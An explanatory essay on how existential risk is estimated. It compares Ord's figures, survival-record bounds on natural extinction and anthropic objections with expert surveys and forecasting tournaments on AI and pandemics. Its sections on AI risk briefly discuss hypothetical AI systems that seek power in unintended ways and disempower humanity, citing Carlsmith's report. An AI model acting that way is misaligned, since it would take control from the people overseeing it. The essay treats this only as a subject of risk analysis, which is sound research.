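# Comparing natural extinction risk bounded by data with technological risk estimated by judgement

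## The comparison and the kinds of probability in it

People who study human extinction usually sort its possible causes into two groups. Natural risk is the chance that humanity is wiped out by something that also threatened our distant ancestors, such as an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption or a natural disease. Technological risk is the chance that a human invention, such as nuclear weapons, an engineered pandemic or advanced artificial intelligence (AI), causes extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. Many writers compare the two and conclude that technological risk is far larger.

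The best-known comparison of this kind is in *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together, and at about 1 in 6 from all causes. Unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose aims conflict with human values) got 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics 1 in 30. Aird (2020), who built a public database of such estimates, recorded the whole set:

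| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
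| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total human-made risk** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total risk** | **1 in 6** |

The AI figure is 1,000 times the natural total. The figure for engineered pandemics is about 330 times that total, and the figure for all human-made risks together is nearly 1,700 times.

Supervolcanoes account for almost all of the natural total; asteroids, comets and exploding stars add about one per cent to it. The total excludes natural pandemics. Ord explained in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that past survival is a less reliable guide to this risk than to the others because disease can now spread through a far more connected world, although modern medicine lowers the risk. Counting these pandemics as natural, as the word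 suggests, doubles the natural total and halves every ratio above.

### Ord's caveats

"Don't take these numbers to be completely objective," Ord wrote, adding that they are not precise and are meant to show the right order of magnitude. In the table's caption he wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Talking to Wiblin and colleagues, he called them "my own subjective estimates" and said that nothing in the book would force a reader to accept them. He included them anyway because a word like "serious" could describe a one-in-a-million risk or a much larger one, and readers would want to know which he meant.

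In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird quotes the book's caveats and finds a factor of 3 surprisingly narrow for this subject. The uncertainty is also asymmetric, since an AI risk of 1 in 10 could easily be a hundred times smaller but cannot be a hundred times larger. A commenter on Aird's post suggested that the 3 comes from rounding to the nearest power of ten. Such rounding can be off by at most a factor of √10, or about 3.16, so "right order of magnitude" and "within a factor of 3" amount to the same claim. This explanation fits most of the table, but not the estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, which is about halfway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 on a logarithmic scale.

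Aird's doubt seems justified for AI. James Fodor, responding to the book in the same year, put existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's figure. Aird notes that Fodor considered only one pathway to disaster and warned readers against taking the number very seriously. Still, a gap that large between two people who had both worked through the arguments is hard to reconcile with a factor of 3.

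Ord's 1 in 6 also allows for the efforts he expects people to make once the dangers become hard to ignore. His guess was about 1 in 3 if humanity carries on as it is. An estimate of technological risk is therefore partly a prediction of how people will respond to warnings, including risk estimates. Supervolcanoes, by contrast, erupt at the same rate whatever people think of them, although preparation could save some of the victims.

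The figures date from 2020. About four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that existential risk from climate change had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. He saw changes in both directions on AI risk. The leading systems had become language models, which are not inherently the goal-pursuing agents he had worried about in his book, but some of the world's largest companies had begun racing to build more powerful systems.

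### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction means that no humans are left. Existential catastrophe is a wider term, which Ord defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia. A plague that killed most people would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt civilisation.

Philosophers have not settled on an exact definition of existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves compares several definitions and tentatively suggests that "loss of potential", properly understood, is equivalent to a suitable definition based on expected value (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability). Ord dates the catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may be well before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that would be the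 last day on which a deflection mission or a food stockpile could still have worked.

The two sides of the comparison concern different outcomes. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years, which limits how high the natural extinction rate can be. Ord acknowledges that this record limits the rate of unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia much less clearly. His figure for AI is the chance that humanity loses control of its future, which could happen with billions of people still alive.

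Commentators often confuse extinction with the broader category that also includes irrevocable collapse. When Wiblin read the table aloud to Ord, he introduced the numbers as chances of human extinction. Ord, in his reply, described the 1 in 6 as also covering irrevocable collapse. The table does not split the 1 in 6 into extinction and other outcomes, so readers cannot tell from it how much more likely technology is than nature to cause human extinction.

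### Three strengths of the dominance claim

The claim that technological risk is much greater than natural risk is the dominance claim. People assert it in three strengths, and often slide between them. Write *N* for natural risk over the coming century and *T* for technological risk over the same period:

- Technological risk is greater: *T* > *N*.
- Technological risk is much greater. Writers seldom fix a threshold, but since Ord was aiming at orders of magnitude, *T* ≥ 10*N* is a fair reading.
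- Technological risk is greater by a stated factor, for instance *T*/*N* ≈ 1,000.

Ord has supported all three. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020), he said that even without precise estimates "we know that this is the most dangerous time so far", which requires only *T* > *N*. In the same conversation, he called present risk "substantially higher" than the natural background. The table implies a factor of more than a thousand.

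The claims that technological risk is "greater", "much greater" or greater by a stated factor need different amounts of evidence. Suppose natural risk, *N*, is below 1 in 1,000 per century, a ceiling Ord offered on that podcast. Then any technological risk, *T*, above 1 in 1,000 is enough to establish "greater", and any above 1 in 100 is enough for "much greater", even if the exact value of *N* is unknown. Stating a factor requires values for both *N* and *T*, because a ceiling on *N* gives only a minimum for the factor.

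Fodor's estimate of 0.05% for AI is 5 times Ord's 1 in 10,000 for natural risk. On these figures the risk from AI is greater than natural risk, but not "much greater" by the threshold above, and nowhere near 1,000 times greater. Fodor's figure for extinction through engineered pandemics, 0.0002%, is one-fiftieth of Ord's natural total and, taken by itself, would make natural risk the larger of the two.

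A low *N* also does not raise *T*. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that humanity's long survival "doesn't show that the anthropogenic risks are high". He reasoned that someone might at first think asteroids and some new technology are about equally threatening. Two thousand centuries without a fatal impact are a good reason to lower the estimate for asteroids, but no comparable record exists that would lower the estimate for the technology. The two estimates then differ only because the one for asteroids has fallen. The estimate for the technology still depends on the person's first impression and on separate arguments about it, which is why so much of the dispute concerns *T*.

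### Frequencies, models and credences

A number like 1 in 10,000 can rest on observed frequencies, on a model of how something works, or on somebody's credence, which is a degree of belief written as a probability.

Dice are the standard example of probability as a frequency. If you roll a fair die several thousand times, a three comes up in about one roll in six, and that proportion is the probability.

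A model estimates a probability from causes rather than from a count of past cases. A driver heading home with the fuel light on has no record of identical trips, but can make a decent estimate of the chance of getting there from the fuel left, the distance and the car's usual consumption, with some allowance for traffic. The estimate is only as good as the model, so an unnoticed leak in the tank would make it badly wrong.

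People use credences for questions that the other kinds of probability don't cover. For example, someone might say there is a 70% chance that a friend will accept a job abroad, without having a record of identical cases or an equation to calculate it from. The number reflects what the speaker knows and how they weigh it.

Ord says in the book that his probabilities are credences. He argues that they can't be long-run frequencies because an existential catastrophe can happen only once. He is estimating the credence that humanity *ought* to have in light of the best available evidence, not reporting a private hunch. That is more ambitious than describing his own state of mind, and it allows others to argue that his estimates are wrong.

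In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), the data scientist Steven Stern distinguishes two qualities of a set of probabilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that the values themselves are right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain, it rains on about one such day in six. Discrimination means that the ranking is right, even if the values are wrong. Checking calibration requires outcomes to compare with the probabilities, and there are none for existential catastrophes, so Stern sees no basis for thinking Ord's values well calibrated.

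Stern then describes Bayesian probabilities (credences that a person revises as evidence comes in) as a kind of ranking. This description is too weak, because on the usual Bayesian view a credence of 1 in 10 is a quantity that determines which bets the person should regard as fair. If the ranking interpretation were right, though, it would greatly weaken the dominance claim, because ranks have no ratios. Ord's entries could then support the claim that one danger is greater than another, but "a thousand times greater" would be meaningless.

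Most estimates mix the three ingredients. Asteroids are about as well measured as any extinction threat, yet Ord's account of them to Wiblin and colleagues uses all three. Astronomers know of four asteroids more than 10 kilometres across on near-Earth orbits and believe they have found them all. The chance of a collision with one that size in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million. Astronomers have also used a physical model to plot the orbits, and none of the four will hit the Earth in the next hundred years, which cuts the risk for this century to a hundredth of the average or less. Comets are harder to track, and the largest are about as likely to strike as asteroids of that size. Whether such an impact would kill everyone, or stored food could carry some people through, is a matter of judgement. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and comets depends on all of these steps,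 and he classes it with his subjective estimates.

Some other estimates are far lower than Ord's. Stern cites a 2022 calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti, based on the record of impacts on the Moon, that puts the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. That is 300 times lower than Ord's figure, though some of the gap probably comes from differences in how big the object must be, whether comets are included, and whether collapse without extinction counts. Ord's supervolcano estimate, on which his total for natural risk depends, is no firmer. Aird lists a 2015 estimate by Pamlin and Armstrong that is more than 300 times lower.

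The estimates for human-made risks are also mixtures, but they rely more on judgement. Ord reached his 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war by multiplying a 5% chance of full-scale war this century by a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential. The multiplication is a small causal model, but both inputs are largely opinion. His 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks is almost entirely credence. He argues that people a century ago would have struggled to name today's greatest dangers, but he conceded that he was less able to defend the number against the view that it should be higher.

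So "data against judgement" is only a rough description of the comparison. The natural side does have a survival bound, an upper limit on the natural extinction rate inferred from how long humans have lasted. This bound would limit the total natural risk even if every estimate for an individual natural risk were wrong. There is no such limit for advanced AI and engineered pandemics, and their risk estimates come largely from expert surveys and individual judgement.

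Critics object that a limit drawn from data and a degree of belief about something unprecedented are different kinds of quantity, so the ratio between them is meaningless. *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk* objects that the future events Ord considers have "effectively no precedent" from which to estimate anything. One reply is that people who must decide which dangers to guard against cannot avoid judging how likely they are, and that stating a number at least lets others see and attack the judgement. Another is that even a rough comparison can guide a decision if the same choice comes out best across the whole range of believable numbers.

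## What the record of human survival establishes

If natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity in every century, our species would have had about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 2,000 centuries. The true chance of extinction per century is therefore almost certainly well below 1%. This reasoning covers even natural threats nobody has discovered yet. Such threats probably exist, because scientists found many of the known ones only recently. For example, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that scientists did not confirm until 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters.

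Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned the reasoning into a formula.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose natural causes give humanity the same small chance of extinction, μ, every year. The chance of surviving *t* years is then e^(−μt). Because humans have survived *t* years, this expression is also the likelihood of μ, which is the probability that we would have survived this long if μ were the true yearly rate. The likelihood is close to 1 for tiny rates and falls towards zero as the rate rises.

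To get an upper limit, choose a cut-off *L* and reject every rate whose likelihood is lower. Setting e^(−μt) equal to *L* and solving for μ gives:

μ = ln(1/*L*) / *t*

With *t* = 200,000 years and *L* = 0.1, the upper limit on the extinction rate is the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.3) divided by 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. At any higher rate, humanity would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also use a much more cautious cut-off of one in a million, which makes the limit six times as high, at about 1 in 14,000 a year. They consider it nearly certain that the true rate is below this.

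The chance of extinction over a century is 1 − e^(−100μ), which at such low rates is almost exactly 100μ. The table applies both cut-offs to the four starting points in the paper.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Limit at *L* = 0.1 | Limit at *L* = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossil | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year (0.115% a century) | 1 in 14,000 a year (0.69% a century) |
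| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 a year (0.073% a century) | 1 in 23,000 a year (0.44% a century) |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 a year (0.039% a century) | 1 in 43,000 a year (0.23% a century) |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 a year (0.0115% a century) | 1 in 140,000 a year (0.069% a century) |

### Where judgement enters

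The limits in the table run from 0.0115% to 0.69% a century, a factor of 60, and all of them come from the same formula. Part of the spread comes from the choice of cut-off, which sets how unlikely our survival must be at a given level of risk before that level is ruled out. Ord used another cut-off in *The Precipice*. According to *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*, he was extremely confident that natural risk is below 0.34% a century, which is what the formula gives for 200,000 years and a cut-off of one in a thousand.

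The starting date matters less, as long as the record is that of our own species. The figure of 200,000 years rounds up an age of about 195,000 years for human remains from Omo-Kibish in Ethiopia. In 2022, *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* matched volcanic ash above the remains to a dated eruption, which raised their minimum age to about 233,000 years, give or take 22,000. That lowers the limit at *L* = 0.1 from 0.115% to about 0.1% a century. The Moroccan fossil would lower it further, but its braincase has more primitive features, so whether to use it depends on where one thinks our species begins.

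Starting from the origin of *Homo* makes the limit ten times tighter, but it measures the survival of a genus, which lasts as long as any one of its species does. Several species of *Homo* have lived at the same time, and all but ours have died out. Two million years of survival by the genus is therefore weaker evidence about how long a single species is likely to last.

The formula also assumes a constant extinction rate. Fossil evidence gives this some support. For example, *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) found that among even-toed hoofed mammals, a species' chance of extinction does not depend on how long it has existed. If humanity's chances of survival instead improved with age, present risk would be below the historical average and the bound would be too cautious. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that the formula still works if the rate has varied, but it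 then limits the average rate over the whole record. That limit applies to present risk only if the risk is no higher now than it was in the past.

### From a likelihood to a probability

A likelihood of 0.1 means that a rate that high would give a 10% chance of surviving so long. It is not the probability that the rate is that high. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a set of credences about μ held before looking at the record. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, notes that someone whose prior strongly favoured high rates could look at all this evidence and still believe in a rate above the bound.

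The simplest prior is flat, which gives equal credence to equal intervals of μ. Combining it with the likelihood e^(−μt) produces a distribution whose average is 1/*t*. For 200,000 years, this is 1 in 200,000 a year, or 1 in 2,000 a century. Under the flat prior, the probability that the true rate exceeds a limit equals the cut-off *L* used to set it, so there is a 10% chance that natural risk is above 0.115% a century.

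But a flat prior favours high rates more than it seems to. It gives ten times as much credence to the range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 as to the range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, simply because the higher range is ten times as wide. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude might prefer to give each of those ranges the same credence. This is a prior flat in log μ. It needs a lowest allowed rate, since otherwise the credence piles up at zero. Starting it at 10^−8 a year, the lowest rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered, makes the average

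e^(−at) / (*t* × E₁(*at*)), with *a* = 10^−8

where E₁ is a standard function called the exponential integral. Here *at* is 0.002 and E₁ is about 5.64, so the average comes to 1 in 1.13 million a year, or about 1 in 11,000 a century. The chance that the risk exceeds 0.115% a century falls from 10% to about 0.6%.

The same 200,000 years of survival therefore support a best estimate of 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 11,000, depending on the prior. Lowering the minimum allowed rate to 10^−10 gives about 1 in 20,000. Ord's total of 1 in 10,000 for natural risk is within this range, though fossil evidence could not show that it is a better estimate than 1 in 2,000.

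Engineers face a similar problem when they estimate the failure rate of something that has never failed. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses one of their formulas, 1/(3*n*) for *n* years without a failure. For 200,000 years of human survival, it gives about 1 in 600,000 a year, or 1 in 6,000 a century. Baum then applies it to the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and the time of writing, which gives about 4 in 1,000 a year. That result is high because the record is short, and the formula would give the same result for a harmless invention from 1945.

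### The survivorship objection

Any species that studies its own past will find that it has survived, whether its world was safe or it was lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom raised this objection to arguments from the Earth's long survival in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), since observers "are by definition in places lucky enough to have avoided destruction". *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) presents a toy model with an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" that measures the size of this bias. In the model, inferences from the past become unreliable once the parameter exceeds 1.

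Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem for catastrophes that destroy whole planets. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before disaster struck. Because the Earth formed relatively late, they calculated with 99.9% confidence that these catastrophes happen at most once in a billion years, which is a chance of at most 1 in 10 million per century. Their calculation doesn't cover disasters that would kill all humans but leave the planet in place.

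Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how long a new species takes to become able to study its own history, a stage they call "observerhood". They then recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate, given that humans survived long enough to reach that stage. The bound on the extinction rate hardly changes if species usually reach observerhood quickly. But if it usually takes hundreds of thousands of years, much of our survival record is what any observer would have to see, so high extinction rates become more plausible.

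In their simplest model, observers have the same chance of emerging each year. The bias is greatest when that chance is close to zero, and the likelihood then becomes (1 + μ*t*)e^(−μt). Even then, the limit at *L* = 0.1 rises only from 0.115% to 0.19% a century, and the limit at the one-in-a-million cut-off rises from 0.69% to 0.83%.

The effect is so small because species in a dangerous world have little time to become observers. If species last 1,000 years on average but take a million years on average to become observers, hardly any will succeed, and those that do will do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years. Observers in such a world would therefore still be very surprised to find that their species had survived for 200,000 years.

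The argument fails if observers cannot exist early in human history. Suppose observers always take a fixed time τ to appear. The likelihood is then e^(−μ(*t*−τ)), and only the years after τ count as evidence. With τ = 190,000 years, 10,000 years of evidence remain, and the upper limit at *L* = 0.1 rises twentyfold to 2.3% a century. With τ = 200,000 years, the record provides no limit.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried models in which observers become more likely to appear over time, or appear only after several steps in sequence. These models come close to a fixed waiting time if the increase is very steep or there are very many steps. For a 200,000-year record to be typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, they needed 16 steps. With that many steps, the chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years was less than one in a trillion, which they considered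 unreasonably confident. They point out that symbolic art and other modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but that some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago.

That evidence is suggestive, although a species needs more than art and good tools to date fossils. Climate may be a better reason to think the wait was nearly fixed. Baum cites research suggesting that civilisation depended on the mild climate that began about 10,000 years ago. Humans had lived through only one earlier such warm period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. Yet even two chances for civilisation to arise are enough to preserve much of the evidence from our survival. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would be about 100,000 times more likely to survive until the earlier warm period than until the present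 one. Unless civilisation was at least 100,000 times less likely to arise in the earlier period, most observers in such a dangerous world would have lived then and found a much shorter record than ours.

Thomas goes further and argues that the bound needs no correction. He starts with an example that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2010. Suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance of a supervolcanic eruption in each period, and life survives only one eruption in ten. Of every 100 periods, 50 are quiet and 5 have an eruption that life survives. The survivors will therefore find eruptions in 5 of 55 past periods, or 1 in 11, when the true rate is 5.5 times that.

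Thomas accepts the arithmetic but objects that it starts from a known eruption rate, whereas geologists have to infer the rate from the record. If the true chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2, life survives ten periods about 0.25% of the time, compared with 43% if the chance is 1 in 11. Survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate. This evidence exactly cancels the bias in the eruption count, so the observed frequency remains the best estimate.

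He finds the same mistake in the observerhood models. They take it as given that humans became observers, but this is already evidence of a low extinction rate, because a species has to survive long enough to become an observer. The full evidence is that humans became observers within 200,000 years and are still alive. The probability of this evidence is e^(−μt), where μ is the extinction rate, multiplied by the chance that a surviving species becomes an observer within that time. That chance does not depend on μ, so it cancels out when extinction rates are compared. The original bound holds even if a species always takes 200,000 years to become an observer.

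Thomas supports this with an imaginary Martian who studies the Earth's history. The Martian would exist whether or not humans had died out, so survivorship bias doesn't affect her and she can use the plain formula. A human who knows the same facts has the same evidence about the extinction rate and should reach the same answer.

This argument depends on a disputed question about how to assign credences when the number of observers is a matter of chance, and Thomas expects disagreement about it. Ord was more guarded when he spoke to Wiblin and colleagues, saying that he had avoided relying on such theories in his book but that some of them, if true, would create problems for parts of it. Even if Thomas is wrong, the bound remains within a factor of two under the simplest observerhood model. Only a nearly fixed wait would seriously undermine the bound, and the case for one is weak.

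### Checks against other species

The extinction of other species mostly had no effect on whether humans would exist to study it, so their record is much less open to the survivorship objection. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a risk of 0.018% a century. The median hominin species (humans and their extinct close relatives) lasted about 620,000 years, which corresponds to a risk of roughly 0.016% a century. Correcting for gaps in the fossil record raises that lifespan to 970,000 years and lowers the risk to roughly 0.01%.

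All these rates are well below the 0.115% limit from our own species' record. But the mammal rate is slightly above the 0.0115% limit from the genus *Homo*, so the checks support the looser limit better than the tighter one. The rates may also overstate the danger of a sudden end because, as *Summary of The Precipice* notes, fossil extinctions include species that gradually evolved into new ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that our own ancestors probably drove some other hominins extinct.

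### Natural risks that modern life has changed

The survival bound applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Ord argued to Wiblin and colleagues that humans are, if anything, harder to wipe out than before. For about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years, they lived only in Africa, so a disaster on that continent could have killed them all. They now live on many continents and grow many kinds of crops.

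By contrast, Mani, Erwin and Johnson write in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that the risks of natural catastrophe have grown as societies have become more complex. The two positions are compatible if the added danger is mostly to civilisation. Solar storms, for instance, did almost no harm until people built telegraphs and power grids. Baum found seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space hit the Earth and prompted some kind of military reaction, and he warns that a government could mistake the explosion from such an object for a nuclear attack. Civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 years, so the survival formula limits the risk of its complete collapse to 2.3% a century at *L* = 0.1. Modern industrial society has a far shorter record.

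Natural disease is the hardest case because modern travel could plausibly have raised its extinction risk, which is why Ord left it out of his natural total. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, criticises earlier analyses for inferring that disastrous pandemics are rare from their near absence in the historical record. He argues that this inference ignores selection biases in the record and changes in the risk over time. Baum, drawing on Manheim, explains that a deadly disease in the distant past might have killed one isolated group and left no archaeological trace. More people also come into contact with wild animals now, and factory farms give animal diseases another route into humans.

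ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after European colonists brought diseases across the Atlantic. Even so, they consider a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, and they report no credible account of how it could happen. Travel may also give some protection. Big Think's *Increased air travel may decrease the chances of a global pandemic* describes a study, mostly by Oxford academics, in which frequent travel exposes communities to milder strains and so reduces the impact of deadly outbreaks.

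Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the survival record is still useful for a natural risk that people have made worse. Suppose someone claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. The record limits the risk before people made it worse to 1 in 14,000 a year on the most cautious reading and 1 in 870,000 on the most optimistic. For the claim to be true, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the risk by more than 14 on the cautious reading, or more than 870 on the optimistic one.

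This reply works well against a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, but that is almost 10% a century, which is an extreme estimate. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a century would still be high enough to matter, and it falls within the 0.115% limit without any multiplication. Large multipliers are also more plausible for disease than they sound. A disease confined to one valley posed almost no threat to the species, however deadly it was. If air travel now lets it reach everyone, the risk has grown by an enormous factor because it started near zero.

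Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also observe that if human activity pushes a natural risk to more than twice the bound, most of that risk comes from human activity. One could then count it as technological in the comparison. Baum suggests there is even a case for abandoning the distinction between natural and human-caused risk. If pandemics that start in nature and spread by aeroplane still count as natural, the survival record sets no firm ceiling on natural risk as a whole, only on the part that modern life has not made worse.

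## How probabilities for AI and engineered pandemics are produced

No survival record exists for advanced AI or engineered pathogens, so researchers get most of their probabilities by asking people. They collect quick answers in a survey, have forecasters argue for months in a tournament, or break a disaster into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. The result depends heavily on whom they ask and how they word the question.

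### Direct surveys

The simplest method is to ask a group of people how likely an outcome is. Researchers usually report the median, the value that half of the answers exceed. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran a survey of this kind at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median answer for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI by 2100 was 5%, according to a collection of estimates that Hadshar compiled with the Forecasting Research Institute.

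Such surveys are cheap, but respondents may give their answers little thought. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, looked for earlier estimates of these risks and found a few policy reports and a conference survey in which people had "really quickly written down their forecasts", he said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

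In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group of people who had published research on machine learning. Respondents assumed that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was again 5%. This is the chance of disaster if such machines exist, with no deadline, so it is not a risk per century. Only about 17% of the researchers contacted replied, and those who worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Dividing up 100% also makes very small probabilities awkward to give. A respondent who thinks extinction is a one-in-a-million outcome has to write 0.0001% and divide the other 99.9999% among the remaining outcomes.

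Selection matters even more in surveys of people who work on preventing these disasters. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related work gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, and their answers differed by a factor of at least 100. They have probably spent more time than almost anyone else on the arguments that AI poses such a risk. But people who find those arguments weak seldom choose this work, so this group's median would be high even if most people who examined the arguments rejected them.

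### Multiplying the steps

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is the best-known attempt to build the probability from parts. Carlsmith considered "APS" systems, meaning AI with advanced capabilities that makes plans and understands its strategic situation, and asked what would have to happen for them to cause a catastrophe by 2070. Hadshar lists the first four steps with Carlsmith's probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

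1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways with a very large impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.

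Multiplying these gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 14%. Carlsmith's final figure for existential catastrophe was about 5%. The remaining steps, in which the systems permanently disempower humanity, therefore had a combined probability of a little over a third.

Breaking the estimate into steps lets critics say which step they reject, but it also means that small differences compound. Raising each of the four probabilities by ten percentage points turns 14% into 25%, and lowering each by ten points turns it into 6%. Larger disagreements about the steps can produce much larger gaps. David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of the argument, put the risk by 2070 at 0.00002%. Carlsmith's figure is 250,000 times higher.

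Forecasters can also mislead themselves with a chain of probabilities. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes how, in 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver imagined a series of stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which came to about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. The stages were probably not independent, since a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones was more likely to survive the rest. An estimate of AI risk would go wrong in the same way if the forecaster considered each step in isolation. It would also be too low if the chain described only one of several routes to disaster.

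Researchers have since put more effort into finding evidence that would settle the disagreements. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested "conditional trees", a method for generating questions about AI risk. The aim is to find earlier events that would change people's estimates of the distant outcome, so that forecasters can learn something before the end of the century.

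### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting things like elections and commodity prices, mostly over a year or two. Those in the XPT had either earned the label in earlier research or done very well in later tournaments run by the company Good Judgment, as Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*.

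The experts came from universities, industry and think tanks, and worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risk or climate change. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who qualified. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. According to the full report, as quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account appears in *The Extinction Tournament*, did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, but met only some of the participants.

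The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams and made final changes.

Throughout, participants wrote explanations for their numbers, producing more than five million words.

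Rewarding accuracy was difficult because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and few people care about a payment in 2100. For short-term questions, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. For long-term questions, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants earn money by predicting what other groups will answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) presents this as a way to test forecasters on questions whose outcomes will not be known soon. Participants also voted for the teammates who gave the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash.

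Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support. Karger described a study in which 1,500 members of the public forecast short-term events. A third had no incentive for accuracy, a third earned money for being right, and a third earned money for matching superforecasters' predictions. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. But the extinction probabilities that people usually quote from the XPT are the participants' *own* beliefs, and nobody was paid for those.

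### What the participants predicted

In the XPT, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. Participants also estimated the probability of catastrophes that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the final medians for events by 2100.

| Cause | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Over 10% die, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% |
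| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.05% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 9.05% |

The expert figures for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens come from specialists in those fields. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the highest extinction risk of any single cause, but the AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'. The gap was wider over shorter periods. For extinction caused by AI by 2030, the AI experts' median was 0.02%, which is 200 times the superforecasters' median of 0.0001%.

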